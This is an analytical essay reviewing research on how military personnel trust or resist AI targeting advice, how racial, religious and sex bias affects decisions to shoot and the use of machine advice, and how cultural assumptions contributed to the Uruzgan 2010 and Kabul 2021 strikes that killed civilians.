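*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to a real decision to use force. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (University of Haifa), they left open whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of worries about AI's limitations and who would be accountable.

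Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, one of the researchers explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The team found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, describes the result as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

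Giving participants more information about the recommendation narrowed the difference, and in Shereshevsky's account removed it. So participants may have objected less to the machine than to the lack of information. A bare recommendation on a screen can't answer questions or be blamed for false answers, as an officer who brings you a target can, and that must matter more when there are families in the building.

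Shereshevsky is right that legal and ethical writers often assume, without evidence, that people will approve whatever a machine recommends. This experiment seriously challenges the idea that soldiers automatically find machines more convincing than people. But it compares trust in machine advice with trust in human advice, while automation bias is defined by comparing reliance on a machine with the machine's accuracy. Soldiers can trust a machine less than a person and still rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

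For example, suppose only half of proposed strikes are justified, whether an officer or a machine proposes them, and personnel approve 80% of the officers' proposals and 70% of the machine's. They are averse to the machine compared with the officers. But of every 100 machine proposals, they approve 70 when only 50 are justified, so at least 20 of those approvals are wrong. These personnel would trust the machine too much and their colleagues even more. The published summaries compare approval between sources but don't report the share of approvals that were mistaken, so readers can't rule this out.

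Officers who are reluctant to approve AI-generated targets may still approve more strikes overall, because AI can generate so many more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. If officers approved nine in ten of the human team's targets and only half of the AI system's, they would approve 90 strikes a year from the human team and more than 9,000 from the AI system. In practice there may not be enough aircraft or ammunition for that many strikes, but a modest aversion to AI would do little to limit the number.

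Shereshevsky calls the experiment "a single study with clear limitations" and says that future work should look for the conditions in which reliance on AI goes up or down. The participants knew that no bomb would be dropped. People may be more careful about civilians when researchers are watching and their friends are not under fire.

### Drone strikes, stated trust and ignored advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found almost the opposite with civilian participants. They saw a quick series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember what it showed and decide whether to fire a missile. An AI adviser then agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but when it disagreed,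 participants changed their decision more often than not, and their accuracy fell.

The task was an artificial memory game, unlike how armies choose targets. But the result shows that a life-and-death subject isn't enough to make people distrust a machine. The participants knew that their simulated decisions were about killing, and they still deferred to advice that was based on no information.

Lushenko (2025), in *AI, Trust, and the War Room*, used a conjoint experiment with members of the US military. This method presents people with descriptions that differ in several features at once, so that the researcher can work out how much each feature affects the answer. It is a good way to learn what sort of AI officers say they would trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work, together with an earlier study of cadets, as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative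 views about how to use and supervise it. Survey answers may not match behaviour, though. An officer can sincerely believe in careful supervision and still click "accept" out of habit after reviewing hundreds of AI outputs in one night.

Researchers on a project for the Australian Army Research Centre made this same criticism of surveys and observed what people did instead. They put participants in realistic simulations where they had to make moral decisions about lethal force with the help of an AI-based decision-support system. The findings suggest that people may not always consider what such a system shows them, although most researchers in the field assume that they at least do that.

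An operator who doesn't follow an AI's advice may have judged it wrong, or may never have taken it in, perhaps because they were busy. Others can examine the operator's judgment in the first case. Both cases would look like algorithm aversion in a table of results, but more reassurance about the system's accuracy won't help an operator who isn't looking at its output.

### Why the results conflict

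Shereshevsky argues that high stakes make people reluctant to rely on machines. *Black Box Warfare* supports this better than a comparison between different studies could, because the same kind of personnel using the same system were more reluctant to rely on it when more civilians were at risk. The drone experiment shows that another factor can outweigh the stakes.

The most likely reason some people follow AI advice more than others is how sure they are of their own view. A participant who has seen a picture for a fraction of a second has little reason to be sure. In the nine-country experiment, people who had failed every practice picture switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. Participants also switched slightly more in the harder rounds. The cadets knew the aircraft fairly well and kept their answers. This pattern need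 not reflect a special attitude to machines, because a sensible person also listens more to a human colleague when unsure.

It also matters whether people form a view before they see the advice. In the aircraft and drone experiments, they had to give an answer first, and changing it meant admitting a mistake. Analysts using Maven usually see a box around the object when they first look at it, so they have no earlier answer to protect, and they may never find out what they would have seen without the box. The cadets, who showed little automation bias, could therefore show more of it a few years later in a targeting cell.

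Time pressure probably has the same effect, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. Seven or ten seconds is short, but the whole survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes. To meet the Army's hope of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, operators would have to do something similar for a whole shift, with a system that is right often enough to make checking feel pointless. Lyell and Coiera's review gives reason to expect the most automation bias under those conditions, but none of these military experiments tested them.

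Then there is the question of how much reliance would have been right. Suppose a person is right with probability p and an AI with probability q, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is:

q × (1 − p) ÷ [q × (1 − p) + p × (1 − q)]

If an "extensively tested" AI is right 90% of the time, a cadet who is right 77% of the time should switch answers when the two disagree, because the AI then has a 73% chance of being right. But the researchers made the advice right in only about half of the trials. At that accuracy, the AI has only a 23% chance of being right in a disagreement, so the cadet should keep their first answer unless the picture was unusually hard to read.

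The same stubborn cadet is therefore averse to AI if judged by the accuracy the description implied, but perfectly calibrated if judged by how accurate the advice really was. Participants couldn't tell how accurate it was, because the description mentioned testing but gave no percentage, and they got no feedback during the test rounds. To measure calibration, an experiment would have to tell people how often the system was right, or let them find out, and then check whether they relied on it more as it improved.

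The two experiments that measured how soldiers or cadets responded to particular recommendations both found considerable resistance, so the evidence so far doesn't support the confident claim that soldiers will do whatever a machine recommends. But both experiments were short exercises with an unfamiliar system, and the worry about rubber-stamping is mainly about systems people know well. I expect trust to grow with months of correct outputs, so it would be a mistake for an army to dismiss automation bias because of these results.

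### Did any of them vary ethnicity or culture?

The aircraft experiments couldn't have detected prejudice about a target, because aircraft features such as wing tips don't indicate ethnicity and the "adversary" had no specified nationality. Horowitz and Kahn sampled nine countries, but their main models use country as a control variable. *Black Box Warfare* reports comparisons by the source of the intelligence, the expected collateral damage and the amount of detail, but not by who the target was. Holbrook and colleagues varied how human their AI adviser seemed, but not the ethnicity of the people in the images.

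An average level of trust can hide a large difference between groups of targets. An operator might follow 90% of the machine's warnings about one ethnic group and 50% of its warnings about another, even though 70% of the warnings are right for both. If the machine flags the two groups equally often, the operator follows 70% of its warnings overall and appears to trust it about the right amount. This operator would have scored well in every experiment described here that measured reliance.

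## Does unconscious bias about race, religion or sex change how people use machine advice?

It probably does in some situations, but researchers have mostly studied bias in decisions to shoot separately from bias in the use of machine advice. In shooting games without AI, a target's race or religious dress affects how readily people shoot. In studies of machine advice about teachers, defendants and job applicants, people have sometimes treated similar advice differently depending on whom it concerned. The results vary, though, and the participants were students, other civilians, officials, judges and police, not soldiers choosing targets.

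### Shooting decisions without a machine

In February 1999, four New York police officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant, after he reached into his pocket. Nobody can know whether they would have waited longer if he had been white. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues used a video game to study whether race affects decisions to shoot. Players saw pictures of places such as parks, stations and hotel entrances, until a Black or white man appeared in one of them holding a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or a wallet. They pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire. Players lost 40 points for failing to shoot an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one, so the rules favoured shooting.

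The first 40 players, nearly all of them white students, had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to shoot. They made few mistakes. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to spare unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. When the researchers cut the limit to 630 milliseconds for another group of students, the difference appeared in mistakes instead of speed. On average, these players shot 3.3 of every 20 unarmed Black men and 2.4 of every 20 unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 1.5 of every 20 armed Black men and 2.5 of every 20 armed white men.

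Players could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.5 in both cases. But their threshold for shooting was about 0.27 standard deviations lower for Black men, so they needed less evidence of a gun to shoot.

The result for unarmed men depends on which pictures are counted. Correll and colleagues left out six that had confused many players, including one of a man whose striped shorts could look like a gun. With those pictures included, the difference in mistaken shootings was no longer statistically significant.

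In a third experiment, 45 students also filled in confidential questionnaires. Students who thought that American culture strongly stereotypes Black people as violent showed more bias in the game (a correlation of 0.37). Their own stated beliefs and prejudices made no detectable difference. In a fourth experiment, with 25 Black and 21 white adults in Denver, both groups showed about the same amount of bias. Correll and colleagues conclude that knowing a stereotype may be enough to produce the bias, even in people who reject it.

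That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The study tested only 45 students, so its correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6. When the team later tested 127 Denver civilians, bias in response speed correlated weakly with personal belief in the stereotype but not detectably with knowledge of it. An army therefore shouldn't expect to identify biased operators by asking them whether they are prejudiced.

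### Trained police and Muslim headgear

Police officers are a closer match for soldiers than students are, because they train with weapons and may have to use them. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues compared 124 Denver officers, 113 officers from 14 states and the Denver civilians. All three groups were slower, by similar amounts, to respond correctly when a picture contradicted the stereotype. But the officers were better at telling guns from phones. The civilians set a lower threshold for shooting Black men, the national sample of officers did not, and the Denver officers were in between.

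The statistics are too weak to show that training removes bias from the decision itself. The overall test of whether the three groups differed in threshold bias wasn't significant (p = 0.16), and a faster version of the game, with 31 officers and 45 civilians, gave only a borderline difference (p = 0.059). Correll and colleagues also had 58 students play twice on each of two days, 48 hours apart. The students' threshold bias fell in the second round each day but had returned by the start of the second day, and their bias in speed didn't change. Police train for far longer, so any reduction in their bias may last longer.

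Later research supports the basic effect but doesn't settle how officers compare with civilians. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* reports a meta-analysis in which Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled the results of 42 shooting studies. They found bias in both the speed of decisions and the threshold for shooting. But *Pulling away from the trigger* describes a large experiment in which race affected decisions about armed men but not unarmed ones. Other researchers have found no bias in police, or a bias in favour of Black targets, according to a review in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* by Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026).

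The version with turbans may be the most relevant to armed forces that have recently fought in Muslim countries. *The turban effect* (Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson, 2008) used police-style photographs of 16 American prison inmates, with a white turban digitally added to the men and a white hijab to the women. Each person appeared with and without the headgear, and with either a gun or a mug or bottle. The 59 Australian students who remained after exclusions had 800 milliseconds to decide about each picture.

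Participants were more willing to shoot people in Muslim headgear. The reported effect size, d = 0.86, is large by convention, but it overstates the practical difference because it reflects how consistently participants' responses differed between the two kinds of picture. Their average threshold, expressed as the likelihood ratio β, was 0.872 with headgear and 0.935 without, a gap of only about a quarter of the standard deviation. They required about 7% less evidence to shoot someone in headgear, whereas the imaginary operator who overestimated how many people in one group were hostile required roughly 75% less. A mistaken belief about the base rate could therefore matter far more than a bias of the size found in this game.

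The target's sex affected decisions to shoot about as much as headgear did. Participants were more inclined to shoot men than women, and most inclined to shoot dark-skinned men in turbans. They were also slightly worse at telling guns from harmless objects when the person wore headgear, so both sensitivity and threshold changed in this study. Before the task, Unkelbach and colleagues gave some students flattering feedback to put them in a good mood and others insulting feedback to put them in a bad one. Angry students tended to shoot more at everybody, while happy students showed the strongest bias against people in headgear. Keeping operators calm and cheerful may therefore not be enough to prevent bias.

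German experiments have partly repeated the result. In *The shooter bias*, Essien, Stelter and colleagues ran the original game with Arab-Muslim targets and 164 participants and found the usual bias in speed. In *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians* (2022), Stelter, Essien and colleagues found no bias among police or civilians with a 630-millisecond limit, but with 850 milliseconds both groups showed bias in speed and mistakes. This conflicts with the usual pattern described in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, in which a shorter limit brings out biased errors. The newer study by Stelter and colleagues tested 208 German officers and 237 civilians and again found bias against Arab men in both groups. At least one small experiment that compared turbans, balaclavas and bare heads found no effect of race or headgear on accuracy.

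Dress can affect slower judgments too. In *A turban effect, too*, Unkelbach, Schneider and colleagues asked participants to select job applicants. Academic achievement influenced their choices most, but at every level of achievement they chose women in hijabs less often. In *Emotion perception bias associated with the hijab in Austrian and Turkish participants*, Korb, Deniz and colleagues (2021) found that Turkish participants saw more sadness in happy faces framed by a hijab, regardless of their stated attitude to the garment. Among Austrians, the misreading was associated with a negative attitude to it. An analyst watching a video feed may form a similar impression before reading the software's assessment of it.

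### What the Implicit Association Test measures

Psychologists also try to measure unconscious bias directly. The best-known tool is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which takes a few minutes on a computer. You sort faces and words with two keys. In one block, white faces and pleasant words share a key, and Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another block, the pairings switch. If you sort more slowly when Black faces share a key with pleasant words, the test scores this as an association between Black people and unpleasantness. In simplified form, the score is:

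D = (average time in the other pairing − average time in the stereotypical pairing) ÷ standard deviation of the times

Researchers decide in advance which pairing is stereotypical, here white faces sharing a key with pleasant words. If a person averages 750 milliseconds in that pairing and 850 in the other, and the standard deviation is 250, D is 0.4. A person with the opposite association is slower in the stereotypical pairing and gets a negative score. The test can also use other categories, such as women and careers or Muslims and danger.

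The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures speed in a sorting task, and psychologists disagree about how much its scores reveal about anything else. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues, found that IAT scores predicted discriminatory behaviour poorly, and no better than simple questionnaires. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, published by Forscher and colleagues in 2019, found that researchers could often shift people's implicit scores a little, but those shifts didn't lead to matching changes in behaviour. If the association caused the behaviour, you would expect changing one to change the other.

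Defenders of the test, led by its inventor Anthony Greenwald, reply that small effects add up when many people make many decisions. They also argue that results were stronger than the average in studies where the test closely matched the behaviour. Most of the interventions that failed to change behaviour were brief, and researchers often measured behaviour once, in a laboratory, so they could have missed a modest effect.

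The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose the correlation between IAT scores and biased decisions is 0.15. About 55% of operators in the higher-scoring half, and 45% in the lower-scoring half, would then be among the more biased half of decision-makers (assuming both measures follow a bell curve). Using the test to keep people out of a targeting cell would therefore exclude many of the wrong people. But the same slight tendency could still affect many people over thousands of decisions, if the laboratory correlation carries over to real decisions, which Oswald and colleagues dispute.

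The shooting games don't depend on this dispute, because they measure a decision and compare groups of targets directly. Unkelbach and colleagues chose the game partly because of their doubts about the IAT. The game's own weakness is that pressing a button marked "shoot" is also a laboratory behaviour.

### Following advice that fits the stereotype

To test for selective adherence, researchers need an experiment that varies both the advice and the group it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran such experiments in the Netherlands and published them in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They also varied whether the advice fitted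 a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group.

Ordinary citizens followed the advice more often when it fitted the stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. They did this about equally whether the adviser was a machine or a person, and they showed no general tendency to trust the machine more. On this evidence, an army that replaced a human analyst with software would have no reason to expect selective adherence to increase or decrease.

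When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found no effect of the stereotype. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal in which the tax authority, using a risk-scoring system, wrongly pursued thousands of families, many with migrant backgrounds, over childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, professionals can learn to avoid the error. But the civil servants also differed from the citizens in other ways, and the first result could have been due to chance. Separating these explanations would require a further experiment with officials who hadn't lived through such a scandal.

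*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises earlier findings that people favour their own opinion over advice even when the advice is good, and that the stronger their existing opinion, the less willing they are to accept an algorithm's advice. These findings help explain selective adherence, because a stereotype can give people an opinion before they receive the advice.

However, people can reasonably want more evidence before they believe something surprising, since one village may really have more fighters than another. An experiment can show selective adherence only if the advice is equally reliable for both groups and participants have no good reason to think otherwise.

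People sometimes prefer advice that challenges their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants facing a dilemma could choose among three AI advisers. The most popular, with 40% of choices, shared their values but recommended the option they didn't favour. The adviser that agreed on both the reasons and the decision got 31%, and the one that agreed only on the decision got 29%. People with time to reflect may want this kind of challenge, but an analyst who has to clear a queue of yellow boxes doesn't choose the adviser and may have little time to consider opposing advice.

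### Race and the use of risk scores

Researchers have also studied the risk scores that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In their 2019 experiment, *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen asked people recruited online to estimate defendants' risk, with or without seeing a computer's estimate. The computer's advice improved people's predictions, but they still did worse than the computer alone. It also pushed their estimates up more strongly for Black defendants and down more strongly for white ones, a pattern Green and Chen call "disparate interactions".

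The most useful evidence about professionals comes from Kentucky, where a state law required judges to consider a risk score and recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied real decisions and found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the cases, because judges see things in a courtroom that no dataset records. Albright adjusted for the charges and other recorded details, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

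In both studies, the disparity arose in how people used the score, so someone who examined only the score would have missed it. How readily people follow advice can also depend on what it recommends. *(De)Noise* (2024) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice to grant bail more readily than advice to deny it. If operators are similarly more willing to follow machine advice to show restraint, that would protect people on the ground. The protection would be unequal if operators readily accepted "not hostile" for one group but kept looking for a reason to doubt it for another.

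### When the machine supplies the bias

A person with no strong view about a group can also pick one up from the machine. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin tested part of this process in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020). Volunteers judged how similar two faces were after seeing a label that gave an earlier verdict, "same" or "different". The label shifted their judgments towards the verdict by moving the threshold at which they called two faces a match. It didn't make them worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones, so they were still looking at the pictures. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person.

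Race produced the same kind of change in the shooting game, and a hypothetical calculation shows what could happen when race and a wrong label act at once. A shooter with the sensitivity that Correll and colleagues measured and a neutral threshold would shoot about 11% of unarmed men. Lowering the threshold by 0.27 standard deviations for one group raises that group's rate to 17%. If a wrong "weapon" label then lowers the threshold by another 0.27 for everybody, mistaken shootings rise from 17% to 24% in that group and from 11% to 17% in the other. The gap between the groups grows from about 6 points to nearly 8, even though the shooter trusts the label equally in both cases. These figures are not predictions, because the two shifts may not simply add up in real people.

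Hiring experiments come closer to testing how bias and machine advice combine. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues had participants screen job applications with simulated AI advice. Participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates when they had no AI or one that treated races alike. When the AI favoured one race, participants mostly favoured it too, sometimes even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The bias in this case came from the AI, and participants mostly failed to correct it. They weren't professional recruiters, and they didn't seem to have strong hidden prejudices.

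An AI's advice can keep influencing people after they stop receiving it. Vicente and Matute's *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical task, some with help from an AI that made one systematic error. The participants it helped kept making the same error after the help stopped. The task had nothing to do with ethnicity, so the experiments show only that people can learn a machine's mistaken rule and keep applying it.

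Glickman and Sharot's *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* describes a feedback loop between human and AI bias. People judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, with a slight tendency towards sad. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated that tendency, and new participants who worked with the AI became more biased in turn. The effect was stronger than when people learned from other people, and participants often underestimated it. In another experiment, people who had seen AI-generated pictures of financial managers, mostly white men, became more likely to choose a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager. Accurate AI advice, however, improved people's judgments.

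*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) suggests that how often people see machine advice affects how they use it. Its experiments compared constant advice with advice that appeared only when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person's first prediction. People responded more strongly to the selective advice and made better predictions with it. They also showed signs of imitating the algorithm, so the researchers worried that repeated exposure could teach people its biases as well as its strengths. Maven's analysts see its detections all day, and it learns from their decisions, so each could pick up the other's biases, as in Glickman and Sharot's loop. Nobody has published a study measuring whether this happens.

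### From courts and laboratories to targeting

The step in the argument that carries over most safely to targeting is that soldiers associate certain groups with danger. They grow up in the same societies as the students, civilians and police in these experiments, and they then get briefings about an enemy who often belongs to a particular ethnic or religious group. Deployment may strengthen the association. In the national police sample, officers from bigger cities with more violent crime and more Black residents showed more bias in how fast they responded, though not in their thresholds. A tour in a hostile district might affect a soldier in the same way, but a correlation among American police can't establish that.

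It is less certain that these associations change a trained person's final decision. The police results conflict, and the shooting games allow less than a second to decide. Even at the pace that Army leaders hope for, each member of a targeting cell would have over a minute per decision. Extra time doesn't guarantee a fair decision, since the Kentucky judges also took more than a second. But it does make the size of the bias in a shooting game a poor guide to its size in a targeting cell.

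For these biases to affect a decision, the operator also has to know which group the person belongs to. A satellite image of a rocket launcher gives no sign of anyone's religion, but a video feed may show a headscarf, and a report may name a man, his village and his mosque. Bias about people is therefore more likely to affect target nomination and written summaries than vehicle labelling, unless the analyst knows whose vehicles they are.

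*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an experiment by Logg and colleagues in which 70 national security professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than 301 lay people did. The professionals heavily discounted any advice they received. If targeting staff behave the same way, the studies of lay people may exaggerate how much of a machine's bias they would absorb. But people who ignore the machine have to rely on their own judgment, which was the source of the bias in the shooting games. The professionals were making forecasts, and the experiment didn't vary the ethnicity of anyone they were judging.

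It is still reasonable to suspect that soldiers follow the same machine advice more readily against one group than another. Researchers could test this with existing technology. Using a replica targeting system like the one in *Black Box Warfare*, they could tell operators how often its flags are right, make the flags equally reliable for two groups, and vary only the names, dress and sex of the people flagged. They would need to count correct and incorrect flags separately to distinguish operators who need less evidence to act against one group from operators who can't read the scene. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference between following the advice 50% and 60% of the time, they would need roughly 400 decisions about each group. Forty operators could make that many in a training exercise by judging 20 flags each, but repeated decisions by the same person carry less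 information than decisions by different people, so a careful researcher would recruit more.

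## How do cultural assumptions about the people being watched shape the reading of an output?

A sensor or model may report that eleven men are standing in a yard, that a car stopped outside a house for four minutes, or that a phone called a certain number. An operator then has to decide what the report means. The men could be planning an ambush or arranging a funeral, and the operator can only choose between these readings by relying on beliefs about how people in that place live. But operators usually know much more about what fighters do than about what the fighters' neighbours do.

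Under Bayes' rule, a clue's strength depends on how common it is among harmless people as well as hostile ones, but briefings about an enemy mostly cover the hostile ones. An operator may learn that fighters travel before dawn, in groups, in pickup trucks, and that they stop to pray. If harmless villagers do all of this just as often, these clues should not change the odds. But an operator who starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the people in a truck are hostile, and takes each of five such clues to double those odds, will reach 32 to 9, or 78%, which is above the 70% strike threshold in the earlier examples.

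### Mirror-imaging and expectation

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote at the CIA for its analysts between 1978 and 1986, drawing on cognitive psychology. He argues that people tend to perceive what they expect, and that they need more evidence to recognise something unexpected. In one experiment he describes, people looked at a blurred picture that slowly came into focus. Those who started with a blurrier version needed the picture to become clearer before they could identify it, because they had already guessed wrong and held on to the guess. Drone crews often start with a poor picture too, at night and from several kilometres away.

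More information doesn't always help. Heuer also describes a study of people who predict horse races for a living. As they received more facts about each horse, their predictions got no better on average, but they became more confident.

*Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* defines mirror-imaging as analysts' assumption that the people they study think as they do. One of Heuer's examples comes from 1977, when American intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear bomb would be useful. That reasoning may have made sense from an American perspective, but South Africa's government saw things differently and built nuclear weapons.

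The political scientist Robert Jervis studied similar errors among governments in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He agreed that people fit new information to what they already believe, but pointed out that this is often sensible, since a scientist who dropped a good theory after every odd result would never learn anything. He also argued that people see the behaviour of others as more planned and coordinated than it is. A government that knows its own mistakes come from confusion will still suspect that a rival's are part of a scheme.

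### The "military-age male"

Some assumptions become official vocabulary. Sarah Shoker's *Military-age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) studies how American officials used the term "military-age male". The term marks out men and boys for different treatment from other civilians, though it doesn't mean "combatant". Blanchard and Bruun cite the book when discussing the practice of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain location are lawful targets.

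Age, sex and place are each some evidence that a person is an insurgent, since most insurgents are men, most are fairly young, and more of them are likely to be in a district where the insurgency is strong. The inverse fallacy is to infer from "most fighters here are young men" that "most young men here are fighters". If 100 of a valley's 2,000 young men are fighters, and the valley has no other fighters, the first statement is true but the second is false, because only one young man in 20 is a fighter.

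Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, notes that the American rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not contain the term, although soldiers and airmen used it when deciding whether they could strike. He quotes an anonymous intelligence source who told reporters that the military labelled a dead man an enemy unless evidence showed that he was not of military age or not a fighter. This is one person's account, but such a rule would make the category look reliable even if it were not. Suppose strikes kill 100 men, of whom 40 were fighters, and investigators can prove the innocence of only 10 of the others. The record will show 90 enemies killed, which will seem to give the next analyst good statistical grounds for suspecting young men.

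The category "military-age male" can get into software through training data. An analyst watching a video types "21 military-age males" into a log, and a developer later uses the log to train a model. The model puts the same label on a new group of men, and the next reader checks the image, sees men, and agrees with the label. The reader has confirmed only the men's sex and rough age, but a commander may take the agreement as confirmation of a threat.

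### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

After a strike killed a group of Afghan travellers in Uruzgan province, the US military released a transcript of how the people involved interpreted the drone footage. No modern AI recommended the strike, but the transcript is an unusually good record of how an operator decides that people in an image are a target.

Before dawn, American Special Forces landed near the village of Khod with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban bomb factory. In intercepted radio messages, someone was telling fighters to prepare for an attack. A few miles to the north, an American gunship found vehicles driving towards the village. The controller who directed aircraft from the ground called the vehicles "bad" within about a minute of hearing about them, and said the Americans would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Holder points out that the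 only connection between the vehicles and the messages was that they were in the same area.

A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew. The crew decided what to radio to the controller, who informed the ground commander. The screeners had no direct contact with the controller.

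The infrared camera showed cold patches on some of the passengers' chests. The pilot said that Afghans had been wrapping their weapons in their loose clothing so that drones couldn't identify them. On this reasoning, the absence of a visible rifle was evidence of hostility, just as a visible rifle would have been. When the passengers later got out without rifles, the crew decided that the rifles were probably still in the vehicles.

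At 5:37 the screeners reported a child. The sensor operator swore and said he didn't think "they" would have children out at that hour. This looks like mirror-imaging, since a parent in a safe American suburb might think the same. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark because they thought it was safer. When they stopped for the ordinary dawn prayer, a crew member took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

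Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that draws on the investigators' interviews, follows the crew's interpretations minute by minute. When a third vehicle joined the first two, the crew called it a grouping of forces. Shortly before 7:00, two fighter jets roared overhead and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were avoiding a fight or trying to "flank" his soldiers (attack them from the side). The screeners twice told the crew that the vehicles were leaving, the second time adding that they were too far away to flank anyone. The crew never passed this on. Jervis might have recognised the error of seeing a plan in a turn that followed a fright. When investigators later asked the controller what the convoy could have done to prevent the strike, he said it could have "travelled north".

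The reports gradually stopped describing the children as children. The screeners had seen one child and then two, but the pilot told the controller about two "possible children". Two hours later the controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The crew said they were about 12, then called them "adolescents", and the screeners accepted the word. The controller replied that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. He and the ground commander told investigators that Afghans fight at a younger age than Americans, and the commander said that some of his own Afghan allies were only 12. They may well have been right, but the fact that a 12-year-old can be a fighter doesn't make it likely that a 12-year-old travelling with adults is one.

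The same people made two opposite mistakes about culture. They assumed that Afghan families would keep children at home at night, as their own families would, and that Afghan children were unlike American ones when it came to fighting. Both assumptions made the vehicles look more hostile. The Geographical Imaginations essay suggests that people mainly noticed the differences between Afghans and Americans that they could read as threatening. A reminder that other cultures are different might have corrected the first mistake but encouraged the second.

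At 8:46, helicopters destroyed the vehicles, 21 kilometres from Khod. Somebody reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. Nobody found weapons. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). That summary of Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry blames the drone crew for inaccurate reporting that ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blames command posts for failing to analyse the situation properly. It recommends better training and standard terminology, but doesn't mention culture. Four officers received formal reprimands and two received lesser admonishments.

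Holder prefers another explanation. The crew and the controller spent their time checking whether they had met the requirements for a legal strike: weapons, adult men and hostile movement. He thinks this gave them a reason to read each picture as meeting those requirements, and little reason to ask who the passengers were. He doesn't accuse them of knowingly misdescribing civilians, and he acknowledges that one case can't show how often this happens.

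### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, an attack at the city's airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians during the U.S. evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing that his forces then received, within 36 hours, more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six drones were watching a compound that the Americans associated with the Islamic State when a white Corolla arrived.

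They followed the car for about eight hours. Its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, picked up colleagues, stopped at offices and carried bags. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with objects that the Americans took for explosives. The *New York Times* later found that Ahmadi had been collecting water for his family, and that he had first stopped at his boss's home to pick up a laptop. McKenzie still maintained that the compound was linked to the Islamic State, and said somebody fired rockets from it the next day. Just before 5 p.m., Ahmadi backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man whom the observers judged to be an accomplice walked up to the car. Two minutes later a missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

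The white Corolla is an ordinary car in Kabul, so its drivers had little else in common. The Americans had chosen this car because it was a white Corolla at a suspicious address, so they could not fairly count those facts against it again. The remaining evidence was what its driver, Ahmadi, did that day, but commuters also carry bags and give people lifts.

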